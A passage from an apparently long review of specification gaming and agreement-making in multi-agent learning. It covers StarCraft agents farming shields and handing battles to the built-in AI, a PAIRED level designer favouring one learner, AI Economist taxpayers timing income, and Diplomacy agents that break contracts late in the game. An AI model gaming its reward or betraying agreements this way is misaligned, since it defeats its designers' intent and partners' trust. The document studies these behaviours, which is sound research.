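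Dharna and colleagues say that the researchers patched the shield exploit but don't explain how. One simple patch would be to subtract a point for every shield point that grows back, so that a complete cycle gives no net reward. If the researchers did change the reward, the fix may have been incomplete, since *SMAClite* still warned about totals above 20 four years later. *JaxMARL* has a StarCraft-like environment with no shields, in which the units get extra health instead. This removes the opportunity for the exploit, although the only stated reason is that shields would seldom recharge during such a short fight.

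The agents also found a way to leave the fighting to StarCraft's built-in AI. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well until the researchers noticed that the units were running out of the "field of control", the area where the training software could command them. Outside it, the built-in AI took over and fought the battle fairly competently. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Their 2019 paper also describes how they switched off the agents' automatic return fire to make them work out their own tactics.

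Dharna and colleagues say the agents broke the simulator after the shield exploit was removed. Foerster's account, however, places this in the first experiments without reward shaping, which had given extra rewards for damage. If the patch was to drop those rewards, it led directly to the second exploit, because farming shields no longer earned rewards but winning did, and the easiest way to win was to let the built-in AI do it. If the patch was something else, the two exploits arose under different reward schemes and either could have come first. The hole in the boundary existed in both cases, so a patch could at most have made it worth using.

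The exploits mainly harmed the researchers, and could have harmed anyone who later relied on the benchmark. Little was at stake inside the game, where the enemy was a script and shield farming even kept its units alive for longer. The benchmark's main measure is the share of battles won, which doesn't count farmed shields. But it would have counted a battle that the built-in AI won on the agents' behalf, so in this respect the second exploit was more dangerous for a benchmark.

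### PAIRED, 2020

In PAIRED, the victim was one of the learners. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted software to design training levels, because people are slow at it and overlook cases. Random levels tend to lack structure. An older alternative, minimax training, rewards a level designer for making the agent score as low as possible, which encourages the designer to build mazes whose goal nobody can reach.

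PAIRED repairs the minimax rule by adding a second learner. The "protagonist" is the agent the researchers want to train, and the "antagonist" provides a comparison. The level designer, also a learning program, chooses a level's parameters *θ*, both learners play it, and the designer's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

Regret = *U*<sup>*θ*</sup>(*π*<sup>A</sup>) − *U*<sup>*θ*</sup>(*π*<sup>P</sup>)

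Here *U*<sup>*θ*</sup>(*π*) is the score of policy *π* on level *θ*, and A and P stand for antagonist and protagonist. The designer and the antagonist learn to increase the difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. On an impossible level both learners score 0, so the designer's reward is also 0. The designer gets the most reward from a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet.

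This works only if the two learners face the same level. The framework allows *θ* to change at every time step, and Dennis and colleagues give the example of forces acting on a simulated robot. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers tried something similar, with a designer that altered the resistance of a robot's joint while the robot was moving. The designer appeared to tell the learners apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, and the training failed.

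The formula rewards exactly this. Once the designer can give the antagonist conditions *θ*<sub>A</sub> and the protagonist different conditions *θ*<sub>P</sub>, its reward becomes

*U*<sup>*θ*<sub>A</sub></sup>(*π*<sup>A</sup>) − *U*<sup>*θ*<sub>P</sub></sup>(*π*<sup>P</sup>)

and it can raise the left-hand score and lower the right-hand one independently. Say scores run from 0 to 1 and the learners are equally good. Then any level they share gives a regret of 0, while a trivial task for the antagonist and an impossible one for the protagonist give 1, the maximum. The protagonist cannot reduce this by improving, because its task is impossible. Lowering the right-hand score is also just what the old minimax designer did, so favouritism brings back the problem that PAIRED was supposed to solve.

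The researchers did not establish how the designer told the learners apart. The two may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which of them was in control. The designer could then push harder in states typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the designer would recognise, since both were rewarded with the same regret. That would be full collusion, but it is conjecture, and the designer could have told the learners apart without the antagonist's help.

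Of the three environments, PAIRED has the strongest case for a repair that created a new exploit, because the exploit relies on favouring a second learner and a minimax designer has none. The protagonist may have been no worse off than under the minimax rule, which could also have set it impossible tasks, but it lost the training the new rule was meant to provide. In the maze experiments, however, where the designer built a maze and both learners then played it, PAIRED worked as intended, and its agents coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained by the older methods.

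### Exploits or inventions

Some of these discoveries were arguably what the researchers wanted, since they train agents against each other partly to get ideas that nobody had thought of. Quanta Magazine describes box surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, and Bowen Baker told the magazine that it was unexpected but "exciting". OpenAI announced with evident pride that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Dharna and colleagues trace exploits and real discoveries to the same process of optimisation. Their example of a discovery is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players thought it looked like a mistake, but they later learned from it.

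Baker and colleagues seem ambivalent about box surfing. They count it as one of six stages of progress, but list it among "unwanted behaviors" in their discussion. Their choice of repairs is perhaps more informative. They left box surfing alone, and it gave the hiders a new problem to solve, but they prevented endless running, to which the seekers had no response. By that standard, the handover to StarCraft's built-in AI and the favouritism in PAIRED were plain failures, because the agents stopped learning what the researchers wanted them to learn.

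Box surfing is useful only in a simulator with the same quirk, so the argument for it has to be that agents learn something more general along the way. Baker and colleagues tested this by retraining hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks. The agents did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of them. On a test of memory and navigation, agents from the last stage scored 20 per cent higher than agents from the first. On tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps, did about as well as agents from later stages.

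## Simulated taxpayers who time their income: the AI Economist

PAIRED gave a learning program control over the levels of a game, while *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) gave one control over income tax. This "planner" sets tax rates at the start of every simulated year, and the taxpayers are learning too. The team, from Salesforce Research and Harvard, revised the simulation in Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) and published the final version as Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), both also titled *The AI Economist*. In all three versions, high earners paid less tax without breaking any rule by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

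### The economy and its planner

The basic version has four agents on a 25-by-25 grid. They gather wood and stone, which they can sell to one another on an open market or use to build houses. A house earns its builder coins and stays on the map, blocking other agents' way. Agents differ in skill. In the 2020 version, they earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins per house.

Moving, gathering, trading and building all cost labour. An agent with *C* coins after tax and a total of *L* units of labour has the utility

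*u* = (*C*<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*

where *η*, set at 0.23 in the 2021 version, makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. Nobody assigned the agents jobs, but the least skilled learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

A game lasts 1,000 time steps, split into ten tax years. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and each rate applies only to the income within its bracket. At the end of each year, the agents receive equal shares of the revenue. The planner can see what agents earn and own but not how skilled they are. In the 2020 version, its reward was based on equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. The planner therefore scores badly if its taxes make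 everyone stop working or if it leaves most of the coins with the best builder.

Training has two levels, with the agents learning to maximise their utility under the tax rates and the planner learning to set the rates. Both learn at once, which makes the process unstable. A new tax schedule changes what each action earns, so a strategy that an agent has just learned may stop working well. The planner, in turn, judges a schedule by the behaviour of agents who may not have learned to respond to it sensibly. These problems are worst early in training, when an agent uses up labour wandering about, rarely builds anything and may lose most of its income to a randomly chosen tax, so it can easily settle on doing nothing.

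Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by starting the agents without taxes. In the later versions they also phased in the cost of labour. They then introduced taxes, gradually raising the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent. The planner at first chose its rates largely at random, so the agents experienced many different tax schedules before it began to optimise. Zheng and colleagues found that the planner's score failed to improve if it began optimising too early. Even with these precautions, the score swung widely early in training.

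### Earning in alternate years

In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues plotted the yearly income of the most skilled agent in one game. The agent's income swung between high and low, and it owed less tax than if it had earned its average income every year. They call this tax gaming and distinguish it from tax evasion, since the agents cannot hide income. The final version charts the tax saved across many games, but the text does not include a figure for it.

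The gaming appeared under the planner's own schedules and under a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rates for a simplified economy with a single period. It did not appear under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax of 2018. The shape of the schedules explains why. Let *T*(*z*) be the tax on a yearly income of *z*. An agent that earns *m* + *d* one year and *m* − *d* the next, instead of *m* in both, saves

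2*T*(*m*) − *T*(*m* + *d*) − *T*(*m* − *d*)

This is the tax on the slice of income just below *m*, minus the tax on an equal slice just above it. It is positive only if the upper slice is taxed more lightly. Under the US schedule, rates rise with income, so timing never reduces the tax. Earning 100 coins in each of two years costs 36.3 coins in tax, while earning 200 in one year and nothing in the next costs 45.3.

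In this economy, the Saez formula mostly produced rates that fell as income rose. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gaming to lower top rates under both the Saez schedule and the AI planner's, but that explanation fits only the Saez schedule. The planner's top rate, on income above 510 coins, was on average higher than the top rates of the other schedules. Its schedule allowed gaming because the rate dropped for income between 160 and 510 coins.

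An example with invented numbers shows who pays. Tax is 30 per cent on the first 100 coins earned each year and 10 per cent on anything above that. One of four agents can earn 200 coins over two years, and the other three earn 40 a year each. If the high earner earns 100 coins each year, it pays 30 a year, or 60 in total. If it earns all 200 in the first year and nothing in the second, it pays 30 on the first 100 and 10 on the rest, or 40 in total. The table gives totals for the two years.

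| | No tax | Tax, steady income | Tax, timed income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High earner's tax | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Tax paid by each of the others | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Each agent's share of the revenue | 0 | 33 | 28 |
| High earner ends with | 200 | 173 | 188 |
| Each of the others ends with | 80 | 89 | 84 |
| Equality × productivity | 320 | 356 | 336 |

The high earner saves 20 in tax but gets 5 less back, so it gains 15. Each of the others loses 5. They would save nothing by timing their income the same way, because if they earned 80 and then nothing, they would stay in the 30 per cent bracket and still owe 24 in tax. Total income is 440 in every column, so a planner that measured only output would not detect the change. The score falls from 356 to 336, losing more than half of what the tax had added.

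Whether the other three have been harmed depends on the baseline. They have 4 coins more than they would have without the tax, and 5 fewer than they would have if the high earner had not gamed it.

If all four agents were high earners, each would gain 15 coins by timing its income, whatever the others did. But if all of them did it, each would pay 20 less tax and get 20 less back. Nobody would gain, and if timing took any effort, everyone would be worse off. In a larger population, the victims might not notice their losses. With 100 taxpayers, a lone gamer would keep 19.8 of the 20 coins saved, and each of the others would lose 0.2.

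The real simulation is harder to judge, because the comparison with a steady income assumes that the agent would have done the same amount of work, which may not be true. Zheng and colleagues found that when the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins went up, the best builder bought less wood and stone. The price of materials fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although neither came near that bracket. Closing the loophole by raising the rate on high incomes could therefore have reduced the poorest agents' sales. Their net loss from the gaming was probably smaller than the lost tax revenue suggests.

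This may also be why the planner left the loophole open, although it trained with agents who were using it. The planner could change the rates but not the brackets or the length of the tax year. In the example, a tax on two-year income, at 30 per cent on the first 200 coins and 10 per cent above, would cost the high earner 60 coins however it timed its work, but the planner could not impose one. It could rule out gaming only by never letting the rate fall as income rose, which could have discouraged the best builder. In the final version, the planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most overall.

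### Did the planner still beat the alternatives?

The AI Economist's tax schedule outperformed the Saez schedule in the simulations, by a margin that shrank in the later versions. The table gives the margins. The second measure of welfare adds up the agents' utilities, with more weight on those who have less.

| Version | Agents | Lead in equality × productivity | Lead in weighted utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
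| 2020 | 4 | 16% | not the main measure |
| 2021 and 2022 | 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

Compared with no tax at all, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

Part of the drop from 16 to 12 per cent may come from a fairer comparison. The Saez formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In 2020, the researchers estimated this from incomes and tax rates in the simulation. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2021 that a standard regression gave a value of about 0.87, while the formula worked best with a value of about 3. They then used the best value they could find, which made the Saez formula a stronger baseline. But they had also changed the simulation, for instance by placing agents of similar skill near each other at the start.

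The later versions tested six combinations of map, starting positions and number of agents. The planner had the highest average score on both measures in all six, though in one its lead over the US schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant. In a much simpler economy, with no trade and no second year to shift income into, agents made a single choice about how much to work, and the planner did no better than Saez.

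Agents gamed both the planner's schedule and the Saez schedule, so the planner's higher score does not show that it handled gaming especially well. The US schedule, which agents did not game, often scored higher than Saez on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The absence of gaming could be one reason, but the schedules differ in too many other ways to tell.

### People under the learned taxes

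In the 2020 version only, Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people. They recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games for real money, earning about $11 on average for half an hour. Each participant was meant to play under four regimes in random order: no tax, the US schedule, the Saez schedule and a schedule from the planner.

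For the human players, the researchers used one fixed tax schedule from the simulations instead of letting the planner adapt. They called it "Camelback" for its shape and divided its income brackets by three because people earned less than the trained agents. They also simplified the game so that only building required labour, and they removed trading because none of the trading interfaces they had tried was usable enough.

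The first batch of experiments had 58 participants and the second had 57. Excluding games with very low output, which was often caused by connection problems or idle players, left 51 games in the first batch and 60 in the second. In the first batch, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. In the second, it beat all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards the poorest players.

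Some of the players found a cruder way to profit at others' expense, by blocking access to areas with wood and stone or trapping other players in corners. The trained agents had not done this. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading was part of the reason. This is plausible, because a builder who shuts in a gatherer in the full game loses a supplier, but without trade the gatherer is only a rival for materials. If so, removing trade to make the game easier to play also removed a reason to leave others alone. The planner could not have prohibited the blocking with any tax schedule.

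The account of the experiment does not mention any human players timing their income. Camelback had a dip in rates that could have made timing worthwhile, but five minutes gave players little time to work that out. The interface also showed how many more houses would be profitable in the current tax period, which probably encouraged players to think about one period at a time.

### How realistic is the gaming?

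Zheng and colleagues wrote in every version of the paper that their tax schedules were not meant for real economies. They cited the small number of agents, the lack of real-world data and the assumption that everyone acts rationally. Another simplification makes it easier for agents to time their income. An agent's utility depends on its accumulated coins and total labour, so a year without income does it no direct harm, as it doesn't have to eat or pay rent. Working twice as hard one year and resting the next takes the same total labour as working steadily, although training discounts later rewards, which gives timing a slight disadvantage. Most people would find such a pattern much harder, though an owner who can decide when to take profits out of a company might not.

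Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), including David Parkes, who also worked on the AI Economist, raise a political objection in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of machine learning for designing economic rules. They describe the original plan as taxing every income level at marginal rates above 50 per cent, with rates of up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. They also warn that learned rules are not guaranteed to withstand strategic participants. People who know that a planner is learning from their behaviour may act differently to influence its rules. That would go further than income timing, in which taxpayers treat the tax schedule as fixed.

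*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of the tax schedules depends on how welfare is measured, and the agents can respond only in ways the simulation allows. Rawat also describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulation by Mi and colleagues in which up to 10,000 households also learned to avoid taxes. Rawat says the AI Economist's smaller economy could not have revealed such behaviour, but this is a mistake, and the same survey mentions the income timing a page earlier. In a later study in the TaxAI environment, output per person under a learned policy was four times that under the Saez schedule and nineteen times that under the US schedule, gains that are hard to believe for any real economy.

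Other researchers have replaced parts of the system with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses one as the planner and reports greater equality without much loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the taxpayers too. Up to 100 of them play workers with different skills and life stories, based on US census data, and choose how many hours to work, while another model adjusts the tax rates. This planner reached 90 per cent of the best attainable welfare when each tax year had 128 steps, but less than 65 per cent with 16 steps or fewer, because the workers had too little time to adapt. One passage of the paper describes the result as better than Saez, and another describes it as similar.

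Their simulation cannot show whether language models would time their income, because workers in it gain nothing from timing. Each day's utility depends only on that day's hours and after-tax income, and the worker's total is the sum over all days. Under a fixed schedule, a worker who alternates between long and short days can always do at least as well by repeating the better of the two. In the AI Economist, by contrast, coins earned in different years go into a single total, so it is worthwhile to shift income between years.

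## Agreements between players: contracts in a gifting game and in Diplomacy

The AI Economist's planner set the rules for everyone, but players can also make their own rules by promising one another what they will do. This is perhaps the most direct way to reduce conflict. However, a promise that resolves a conflict between two players can still leave a third worse off, depending on where the gains come from and who can refuse the deal.

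### Three players with five chips each

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied agreements in a small game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, in their own colour. On every turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. After 15 turns nobody has chips of their own colour left, and whoever holds the most chips wins. The winner gets a payoff of 1, split equally if players tie for first place.

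If all three players always discard, they finish with no chips and get a payoff of 1/3 each. Two players who give each other even one chip can beat the third and get 1/2 each. But a player who has received a chip can discard instead of giving one back, and then wins alone. The table shows the payoffs of A, B and C, in that order, for a simplified version in which each player has one chip and C always discards.

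| | B gives to A | B discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gives to B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A discards | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

For A and B this is a prisoner's dilemma in which discarding counts as defecting. C gets something only if neither of them gives. If one gives and the other breaks a promise to do the same, C still gets nothing, because the cheat takes the whole prize. C is protected because A and B don't trust each other enough to start giving.

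Three agents trained by reinforcement learning quickly settled on discarding everything. The researchers then replaced one of them with a program that copied one of the other two. The copied agent learned to give, and the pair shut out the third player. The agents could therefore take advantage of a partner that returned favours, but they did not learn to return favours themselves. Such dilemmas seem to be common. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player, two-action games, and in 54 per cent of them one player could create a social dilemma for the other two by sticking to a fixed policy.

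In the next experiment, the agents could make contracts. At each step, a player could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two players' offers matched, the software blocked all their other moves, so neither could break the agreement. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two tied for first place and the third got nothing. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair. They discarded fewer chips as training went on, and agents who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

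In a second version, agents could break a contract, but an agent that had not kept its promise within six time steps lost 1 point of reward. In the cut-down game, this penalty reduces the payoff for cheating from 1 to 0, which is less than the 1/2 for an honest swap.

However, agents could also avoid the penalty for broken promises by never making any. Early in training, when agents acted more or less at random and broke most of their contracts, this was much easier to learn than keeping promises. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by making agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time, until the agents had learned that contracts could be kept.

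Even then, the first contracts the agents learned to sign were promises to discard, which they were already doing, so counting signed contracts would have suggested that cooperation was growing before it had any effect on the game. Later the agents discovered contracts to swap chips, and again two players got 1/2 and the third got 0. They gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they sometimes broke their contracts and some of the earlier mistrust remained.

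### Why somebody had to lose

The two forms of contract differ in how much cheating they allow, but the third player, C, loses under both because the three payoffs always add up to 1. If A and B together go from 2/3 to 1, C must go from 1/3 to 0. A game with a fixed total is equivalent to a zero-sum game, since subtracting 1/3 from each payoff makes the total zero and changes nobody's incentives. In any such game, an agreement that raises its signatories' combined payoff lowers everyone else's by the same amount. Better enforcement cannot change this, and it may make matters worse for C by giving A and B a reason to trust each other.

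With three equally skilled negotiators, the loss can fall on different players in different games. If each is left out in a third of the games, each gets 1/2 in the rest and averages 1/3, as before. Contracts then make the results more uneven without changing anyone's average. An agent that cannot sign contracts is worse off, because it loses its 1/3 in every game.

Hughes and colleagues draw an economic analogy, though they advise treating it with great caution. Without contracts no chips change hands, so the game's "gross domestic product" is zero, while with contracts players trade chips. But the total prize is 1 in both cases, and trade only determines who shares it. The volume of trade would therefore be as misleading a measure of success as the number of collisions was for the manager who painted a line in the passage.

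The alliance is not specification gaming, though, because the researchers added contracts so that agents could form alliances. The new rule served its purpose, even though C is worse off than under the old rules. The agents that avoided punishment by signing nothing come closer to gaming, but they mainly inconvenienced the researchers.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger test of the same idea. In this board game, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War, and each tries to control most of the specially marked provinces, called "supply centres". Everyone moves at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even if the other unit belongs to a different player. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a red unit and a blue unit both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in because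 they are equally strong. If a second red unit supports the first, red takes the city.

Diplomacy players negotiate before each move. The rules do not make them keep their agreements, and human players are known for honouring agreements until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that already played well without communicating. They added two ways to negotiate, both using formal contracts that cover only the next turn:

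- Mutual Proposal: any two players can agree to peace, which takes effect if both propose it. Neither may then attack the other's units, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. A player can be at peace with several others at once.
- Propose-Choose: each player can offer every other player a contract that lays down exactly what all the units of both will do. Each then picks one of the contracts it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both of its parties pick it. Players therefore compete for partners, and a lopsided offer is likely to fail.

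A player has at least 10²¹ possible moves per turn, so the agents cannot examine every contract. They sample some possible moves, simulate the next turn with and without a contract and estimate how each player's chance of winning would change. For the second protocol they rank contracts by a formula from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two parties' gains:

(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub><sup>0</sup>) × (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>0</sup>)

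Here *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the parties' chances of winning under the contract, and *d*<sub>1</sub><sup>0</sup> and *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>0</sup> are their chances without it. Suppose two players each have a 10 per cent chance without a deal. A contract that gives both of them 14 per cent scores 4 × 4 = 16. One that gives them 19 and 11 per cent scores only 9 × 1 = 9, although the two players' combined chance is higher. The formula favours contracts that split the gains evenly, but it has no term for the other five players, whose combined chances fall by 8 percentage points under the first contract and 10 under the second.

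In games that mixed negotiating and silent agents, the negotiators won up to 56 per cent more often than the silent agents under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, so it was presumably largest when six of them faced one silent player. If win rates add up to 100 per cent, a ratio of 2.49 in that case means that each negotiator won about 15.6 per cent of games and the silent player 6.3 per cent. Seven equal players would each win 14.3 per cent without negotiation, so each negotiator gained a little over one percentage point and the silent player lost eight. If the silent player also learned to negotiate, all seven would return to 14.3 per cent.

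### Breaking a deal, and the price of it

So far, the software had made the agents keep their contracts. Kramár and colleagues then removed this restriction and introduced "deviators". A Simple Deviator signs contracts and then plays as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator signs and then looks for its best move on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. If a lone deviator won three times as often as each of the six honest players, it would win a third of all games and each of them would win 11 per cent.

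The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with anyone who has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and spend the rest of the game trying to make the deviator lose. They choose moves that maximise

*V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *αV*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's own chance of winning, *V*<sub>*j*</sub> is the deviator's, and *α* determines how much the agent cares about punishment. The researchers set *α* to 1, so a Sanctioning Agent will accept a loss of 2 percentage points in its own chances to cost the deviator 5.

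Refusing deals reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. Sanctions were more effective. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

But a Conditional Deviator cheats whenever it sees even a slight gain, so it gets punished early. The researchers therefore built a "Learned Deviator", which behaves honestly until the immediate gain from cheating is above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. They tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games for each pair, with one deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. The table shows how the most successful versions behaved.

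| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent's win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is tiny. A lead of 1.7 per cent over six equal opponents means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. The figure in the last row is much larger, but the deviator waited until its opponents were weak, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway.

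Sanctions thus made nearly all the promises reliable, and the remaining betrayals came near the end of the game, when little time was left for punishment. Human players also betray each other at this stage. Kramár and colleagues suggest that this may be because Diplomacy, by design, rewards betraying an opponent who can no longer respond.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 99.7 per cent figure. The Learned Deviator could adjust only two thresholds, so a system with more freedom might find better ways to cheat. The figure also covers only violations of a contract's terms, and each contract expires after one turn. A player could make peace, use the turn to move its units up to its partner's border, then decline to renew the agreement and attack. This would defeat the purpose of the peace without breaking any contract, so it would not trigger a sanction.

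It is also doubtful whether agents would keep punishing. In the example above, the sanctioner gives up 2 points and the deviator loses 5. Since only one player can win, the other five players gain those 7 points between them without doing anything. So every player would rather leave the punishment to someone else, a problem that also arises when people or agents share a fishery. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not in one, because an agent could gain by giving up sanctions or starting to cheat. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help keep players honest.

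The agents in this study could exchange only formal contracts, whereas Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, negotiates in ordinary language. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes Cicero's communication as more transactional than that of top human players and says it relied on good strategy instead of building alliances. Winning more games is therefore not good evidence that a negotiating agent has become better at cooperating.

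### Contracts that anyone can refuse

Outside such games, agreements can increase the total that players share. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a setting mixed-motive if the participants have reasons both to compete and to cooperate. The total is not fixed in these settings, so a contract can benefit its signatories without harming anyone else.

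Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that leave everyone free to act as they like but move rewards between them. One agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma with a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5:

| | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
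| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, both players defect and get −2. With it, cooperating is always better and both get −1. The payments cancel out, but the players' total rises from −4 to −2 because the contract changes what they do. Both players are better off, so neither has a reason to veto it.

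Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If everyone can see the full state of the game, one agent makes the proposals, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every equilibrium that does not depend on empty threats gives the highest possible total. In the proof, the proposer offers a contract that punishes any departure from the best joint plan so heavily that nobody departs from it.

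The theorem says nothing reassuring about how the players divide this total. The proposer can add a signing fee, and the others will accept as long as they do no worse than without a contract. The proposer's payoff in equilibrium is therefore

*W*\* − (the sum of what the others would get without a contract)

where *W*\* is the highest possible total. In the example, *W*\* is −2 and the other player would get −2 without a contract, so the proposer can charge a fee of 1 and end up with 0, while the other player still gets −2. The proposer takes the whole gain. By the old-rules baseline nobody has lost anything, but compared with an even split the second player has lost 1. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this harmless for a fleet of robots with one owner and clearly unfair in some other settings. They suggest limiting how much a contract can transfer, although this may reduce the total.

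The guarantee no longer holds if more than one agent can propose contracts. An agent can use a contract to steer the game into a position where the agent would do well without a further deal, so the next proposer has to offer it more. This resembles specification gaming because the agent uses a contract, which is meant to improve joint results, to strengthen its own bargaining position, and the total can fall.

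The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, but an agent gets no reward for cleaning it. Under a contract, the other agents give the cleaner some of their reward for every piece of waste it removes. Ordinary training worked poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Results improved when the agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts and then learned which ones to propose. With this method, agents using contracts earned a higher total reward than selfishly trained agents in every game except the two-agent version of an apple-harvesting game, where the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way.

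The researchers wrote the contract terms by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payments. Such terms can be exploited. Agents in Cleanup cannot add waste to the river, but if they could, a contract that paid them for each piece removed would give them a reason to dump waste and then be paid to remove it.

The veto is the biggest difference from Gifting and Diplomacy, where two players could sign a contract without the others' consent. If A and B needed C's consent to swap chips, C would refuse unless they gave C at least 1/3 in compensation, their entire gain. Giving every player a veto would therefore make such alliances pointless in a zero-sum game, while still allowing agreements that increase the total payoff.

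### Language models and four ways to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar rules help language models. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. None of them is among the strongest now available. The models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination of players, with instructions to maximise their own points. These dilemmas included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in which three players decide whether to pay into a common fund, which then grows by half and is shared equally.

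Tewolde and colleagues compared play without any help to play under four kinds of rule:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember what happened in recent rounds.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but players can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public and depends on who else has handed over their choice.
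- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For the last two, each model drafts a proposal, and the models vote to choose one. A contract then takes effect only if everyone accepts it. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

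| | Average score | After successful models spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Every rule helped, but by very different amounts, even though full cooperation can in theory be an equilibrium under nearly all of them. Players won't necessarily reach that equilibrium. Unlike in the set-up with a single proposer, it is also an equilibrium here for everyone to defect and reject every contract.

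Reputation did surprisingly poorly. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, and seeing more history made them less likely to cooperate. Contracts probably did best because they left the models little to work out. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

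The averages do not show how the models divided the gains. Tewolde and colleagues note, citing a later version of the work by Christoffersen and colleagues, that some types of contract rule out wasteful outcomes but distribute welfare unequally. Their own results for the public goods game may be an example. In that game, each player gets 1 if nobody pays in and 1.5 if everybody does. Contracts raised the average from 1.02 to 1.44, close to the maximum. But Claude's average fell from 1.04 to 0.85, while Qwen got 1.78, which is more than the game itself pays when everyone cooperates, so the difference must have come from payments between players.

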